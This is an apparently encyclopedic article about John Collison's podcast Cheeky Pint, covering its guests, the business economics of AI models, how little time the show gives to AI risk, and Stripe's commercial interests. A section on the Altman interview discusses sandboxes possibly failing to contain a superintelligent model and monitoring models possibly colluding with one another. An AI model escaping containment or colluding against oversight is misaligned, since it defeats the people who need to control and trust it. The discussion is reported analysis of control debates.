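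Michael Byrne, a political economist at University College Dublin, thought Collison had missed the most important cause of the housing shortage. The 2008 financial crash bankrupted developers and drove thousands of builders abroad, and the state cut its output of social housing by 90%. Collison mentions the fall in investment after the crash but treats it as a temporary setback. His own evidence partly supports Byrne. He cites the 93,419 homes built in 2006 as proof of what Ireland could once do, but 2006 was the height of the property bubble. He also praises the motorways and tunnels that the country built between 2000 and 2015, when it was already creating new agencies rapidly.

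Even so, Byrne wanted the government to explore giving the cabinet more power. Emma Howard, an economist at TU Dublin, also saw merit in the idea, but asked whether ministers would use that power for the metro or for data centres. Eoin Ó Broin, housing spokesman for the opposition party Sinn Féin, called the essay "neo-Tory" and feared a return to the deregulated building of the past.

Other critics objected to a billionaire's influence. The magazine Village (2026) accused Collison of declaring war on "regulation, planning, justice and the facts". *Europe does not need Patrick Collison to fix it* (The Irish Times, September 2026) argued that the brothers were using their wealth to shape public debate, and that John's case for Ireland mirrored the deregulation Patrick supports in the United States.

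## The Cheeky Pint podcast and its interviews on AI

On Cheeky Pint, John Collison interviews founders and executives in a pub. The name is Irish and British slang for a quick drink that the drinker perhaps shouldn't have. Marc Andreessen, an investor and co-founder of the early web browser company Netscape, had to ask what it meant when he was a guest. The usual drink is Guinness, but Collison opened his October 2026 interview with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman by noting that it featured the show's first IPA.

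Stripe released a 56-second trailer on June 16, 2025, and the first two interviews two days later, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint*. The guests were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a former colleague of Collison's, and Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer. Both interviews lasted about half an hour, and the next two were shorter. In August, Collison talked to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for just over an hour, and most episodes since have been about that long or longer. The longest, with Elon Musk in February 2026, ran two hours and 46 minutes.

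Collison sometimes brings in a second interviewer who knows the guest's field. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined him to interview Musk, and the investor Elad Gil joined him to interview Sundar Pichai of Google. The episode notes on Play Podcasts' *Cheeky Pint* also list Matt Huang of Paradigm as a co-host of the interview with the founders of the prediction market Kalshi. Patrick Collison took part in a two-hour interview with Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly.

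The show came out almost weekly for much of its first year and then nearly stopped. Directories listed 35 episodes at the end of April 2026, including the trailer and John's reading of Stripe's annual letter. By November 10, the German directory page *Cheeky Pint* listed 42. Only two of the seven additions came out in the six months before October 20, and the other five date from October 20 or later. Stripe was bidding for PayPal and buying OpenRouter during the break, which may or may not explain the slowdown.

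Most of the guests do not run AI laboratories. Of the 33 interviews up to the end of April, four were with founders or chief executives of companies that train the most advanced models (Brockman, Amodei, Musk and Pichai), or five if Satya Nadella of Microsoft is included. Other guests run companies that deliver blood by drone, keep accounts for farmers or design nuclear reactors for the army. In the autumn of 2026, Collison interviewed the head of the Mercedes Formula 1 team, the chief executive of United Airlines and the founder of a uranium enrichment company. AI comes up in many of these conversations, but usually as something a business buys or sells.

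### The business of AI

Collison's interview with Amodei was mostly about how an AI company makes money. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $4 billion, and Collison wanted to know how a business could grow that fast and still lose more each year. In the transcript published by Cheeky Pint, Amodei answers with a simplified example. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while a third costs $10 billion to train.

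The company's accounts then show losses of $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion. But each of the first two models has earned twice what it cost to train, so Amodei suggested treating every model as a separate small company. His example left out the cost of running the models, which he assumed would not change the result. The example also depends on the next model being good enough to sell. Amodei accepted that progress might stop, leaving a company with a very large bill and little return.

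Collison compared this to spending money to win a customer. If the customer pays back the cost within nine months, he said, "you'll do that all day long". He suggested that Anthropic's models paid for themselves in nine to twelve months. Amodei would not make "any specific claims" but said the business looked very viable when viewed one model at a time.

Amodei thought programmers had adopted AI fastest because they were close to the people who built it and liked trying new tools. He thought large companies moved slowly even when their chief executives were convinced. As an example of where AI was already useful, he cited the drug company Novo Nordisk, where a clinical trial report normally took about nine weeks to write. Anthropic's model Claude could draft one in five minutes, and a person then needed a few days to check it.

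That checking matters because, as Amodei explained later in the conversation, an AI model sounds just as fluent when it is wrong, even though it may make mistakes less often than a person. A caller knows not to trust a drunk customer service agent who slurs his words. Collison summed up the problem by saying that someone needed to invent slurring for language models.

The other interviews with AI executives also focused on business and technology. Cheeky Pint describes a conversation with Brockman about research, energy shortages and a moment when he thought OpenAI was doomed. Nadella explained why he thought current spending on data centres differed from the dot-com bubble. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and co-founded the customer service company Sierra, argued that software companies would eventually charge for results. He also thought businesses should measure AI's productivity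 by the process it improves rather than the person it helps. Pichai discussed Google's capital budget of about $180 billion and called 2026 the year of the "supply crunch", with memory chips and electricity both running short.

### How much time the show gives to risk

Stripe divides each episode into titled chapters with start times, so readers can see roughly how long a conversation stayed on one subject. The table covers the seven interviews with the people most closely involved in building AI models.

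| Guest | Date | Length | Chapter on safety or control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | June 2025 | 32 minutes | None | – |
| Dario Amodei | August 2025 | 63 minutes | "AI advancements vs. safety regulations" | 5 minutes |
| Satya Nadella | November 2025 | 79 minutes | None | – |
| Elon Musk | February 2026 | 166 minutes | "Alignment" | 23 minutes |
| Bret Taylor | March 2026 | 101 minutes | None | – |
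| Sundar Pichai | April 2026 | 69 minutes | None | – |
| Sam Altman | October 2026 | 52 minutes | "Sandboxing" | 7 minutes |

That comes to about 35 minutes in more than nine hours, or 6%. Two-thirds of it is in the Musk episode's chapter on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even in that episode, more time went to Musk's plan to put AI computers in space.

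Chapter titles are a rough guide and probably understate the total. For example, Collison asked Altman whether it had been a mistake to train models in hacking skills during a chapter called "Internet early days", and Amodei raised his worry about governments using AI against their own citizens while discussing defence contracts. But the titles show what Stripe expected listeners to look for.

### The exchange with Amodei

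A five-minute exchange near the end of Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*, starting at 57:11, drew more argument than the rest of the interview. Amodei had said elsewhere that AI might produce economic growth of 10% a year. Collison asked whether the big risk was therefore that "we slightly misregulated or we slowed down progress", so people missed out on a great deal of welfare.

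Amodei took seriously the harm delay could do. Members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. But he thought some of the dangers could destabilise society or threaten civilisation, and proposed accepting growth of 9% instead of 10% to guard against them. "I don't want to stop the reaction, I want to focus it," he said.

The effect of losing one percentage point of annual growth compounds. After ten years, an economy growing at 10% a year is 2.59 times its original size, while one growing at 9% is 2.37 times, or about 9% smaller. After 20 years the gap is about 17%. Growth of 10% is only a possibility, and Amodei did not say which safety measures would lower growth by a point or how much danger they would remove.

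Whether the slower path is worth taking depends mostly on that last number. If someone cares only about output in the tenth year, and thinks a catastrophe would reduce it to nothing, the slower path is better for them if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least about nine percentage points. That would be hard to achieve with any set of rules unless the danger is large to begin with. Someone who also counts the deaths would accept a much smaller reduction.

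One listener rejected the premise of Collison's question in a comment on the interview. He drew on a 2014 essay, *On Progress and Prosperity*, by Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI. Christiano argued that material progress has limits and must stop long before human history does. On this view, slower growth only delays reaching the same ceiling and leaves distant descendants hardly worse off. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy its entire future, so avoiding one matters far more than a percentage point of growth.

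Another reader replied that this works only for people who value the far future as much as the next few decades. He saw little evidence that many people care about what happens in thousands of years, let alone millions, and thought those who do were unusual. He is probably right about most people, but his point weakens Christiano's argument more than it helps Collison's. Amodei was worried about dangers within a few years, and people who don't care about the far future can still want insurance against those.

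Amodei also said that pausing AI was "just not possible" because America's adversaries would carry on regardless. He said that when he proposed even slight restrictions, he faced opposition backed by many trillions of dollars of capital. The listener who cited Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had written in March 2023 that it might need to help halt AI progress if making the technology safe proved close to impossible. Anthropic had also promised to act as though safety might be that hard until there was good evidence otherwise. Collison did not ask about any of this and moved on to legislation.

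In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is consistent with what he told Collison, since one company's delay is far from stopping the technology. But it shows that a leading company could slow down by itself, at least for a few weeks, and it would have been useful for Collison to ask him about that in 2025.

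Amodei supported SB 53, a California bill that would require AI companies to disclose their safety practices. He had been less keen on the first version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, because it prescribed particular tests. He feared those tests would soon look foolish, and that companies would then obey the letter of the law and stop taking safety rules seriously. SB 53 later became law and took effect in January 2026.

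### Altman and the sandbox

Collison pressed Altman harder, perhaps because the subject was closer to engineering. Researchers had recently used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In the transcript of *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Collison argues that repairing programs one at a time is not enough, and that changing how they are built would be harder but "a much more durable fix". Altman agreed and said AI had made such rewriting practical.

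Collison then asked whether "the cyber RL" had been a mistake. RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. He argued that models had become good at hacking partly because companies had trained them for it. Altman granted that the public could fairly ask who had wanted this. He did not say whether OpenAI should have trained its models this way, and instead discussed the industry's failure to explain why AI's benefits justify its risks.

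The longest exchange about safety concerned sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. In Huxiu's edited Chinese version of the interview, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), Collison said he had assumed that enough effort would produce a sandbox as secure as a maximum-security prison. He was surprised that people at OpenAI and similar companies were pessimistic about achieving this.

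Altman said that today's sandboxes could be much better and that building stronger ones was a priority. But he asked whether anyone would trust a sandbox to hold an AI a million times smarter than the best human security experts, especially if it could discover scientific principles that people did not know. Collison replied that people could use the models to help build the sandbox. Altman answered that this would be safe only if people already trusted the model doing the building. He expected sandboxes to work for a time, and monitoring of a model's reasoning and internal activity to help after that. He thought people would eventually have to be confident that the model was aligned.

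Collison tried again, asking whether developers could give different models competing incentives so that they would monitor one another. Altman called this promising. But the difficulty he had just described remains, because models that monitor each other might also cooperate. Neither man discussed that in Huxiu's version.

Altman would also prefer a trillion AI systems slightly more capable than people to a single system that is far more capable, and the episode takes its title from this preference.

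### What Collison himself thinks

Collison's own statements are a better guide to his beliefs than his interview questions. He may have asked Amodei about slowed progress because he shares the worry, or because it was a good way to get an answer. Most of his statements are about products. He told Amodei that if AI progress froze immediately, there would still be "like 10 years of good products" to build from what already existed. He complained that people still typed into text boxes much as they had in the 1970s. He also expected start-ups to find the best uses of AI first, because they have no existing departments to consult, and expected large companies to copy them.

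He was most enthusiastic about medicine. Even a good doctor, he said, has very little time to think about any one case. He thought more intelligence in medicine would help ordinary people directly.

Collison made his clearest remark about regulating AI at the end of the Amodei interview, when he compared AI to modern banking, an "inherently very risky activity" that works pretty well now that governments have figured out the rules. This is a real concession from the president of a payments company, who has spent his career dealing with those rules. It suggests that he objects to bad regulation of AI, not to all regulation. He spoke about Europe in a similar way. In the *Stripe Podcast* transcript published by Levels, he separates European rules that are simply bad from those that cause trouble because they differ between countries, such as employment law.

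The banking comparison has a weakness he did not mention. Governments learned to regulate banks through a long series of failures, and the economy recovered from each one. Amodei argues for insurance because some AI failures might leave no chance to try again.

The essay in *Collison on AI* (Mullenweg, 2026), which circulated in November 2026, is by Patrick Collison and is not evidence of John's views. It draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the 19th-century French writer on American democracy, who feared that people might become comfortable and lose their ambition.

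### Stripe's interest in the show

Stripe publishes Cheeky Pint and advertises its products on the show. Most recent episodes pause for a segment of 30 seconds to a minute on a Stripe product or event. Cheeky Pint's episode list for March 2026 includes segments on Stripe's tax software, its fraud detection and its tools for shopping by AI. The interview with Altman paused for a segment on Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up companies.

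Some guests also do business with Stripe, which gives Collison a reason not to embarrass them. Pieter Levels, a Dutch programmer who runs several internet businesses alone, has used Stripe since about 2014 and spent part of his episode discussing it. Stripe owns both companies whose founders appeared in a special on stablecoins. OpenAI has partnered with Stripe on agentic commerce, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use Stripe's Metronome billing software.

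The subjects also fit Stripe's interests. Agentic commerce has its own chapter in the interviews with Nadella, the Shopify founder Tobi Lütke and the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Those three chapters total 35 minutes, almost exactly as long as the safety chapters in all seven AI interviews combined. Collison would naturally ask about the business he knows, so this need not mean that Stripe told anyone what to discuss.

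His position also has advantages. Chief executives who have little time for journalists may make an hour for the president of a company they work with, and he understands their finances well enough to ask useful questions. When he asked Altman how OpenAI decides what to spend on computing, he learned that a single proof about the equations of fluid motion had cost about $10 million. OpenAI's mathematical research as a whole had cost several hundred million. Huxiu published its translation the day after the episode came out, so the details reached readers beyond the show's audience.

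Guests are sometimes critical of Stripe. Thompson gave Collison what the episode notes call "very direct feedback" on how Stripe handles bank transfers in the United States, and Mackenzie Burnett, who runs the farm accounting company Ambrook, told him what she would do if she ran Stripe. But Stripe can publish criticism of a payment product more easily than a tough interview with a partner.

Altman's remarks on pricing show how closely Cheeky Pint's journalism overlaps with Stripe's business. He disliked charging by the token, and OpenAI had planned to charge per task instead. Customers objected strongly because they preferred a unit they could count, even if it cost them more. Both listeners and Stripe, which sells software for metering usage, learned something new about how companies buy AI.
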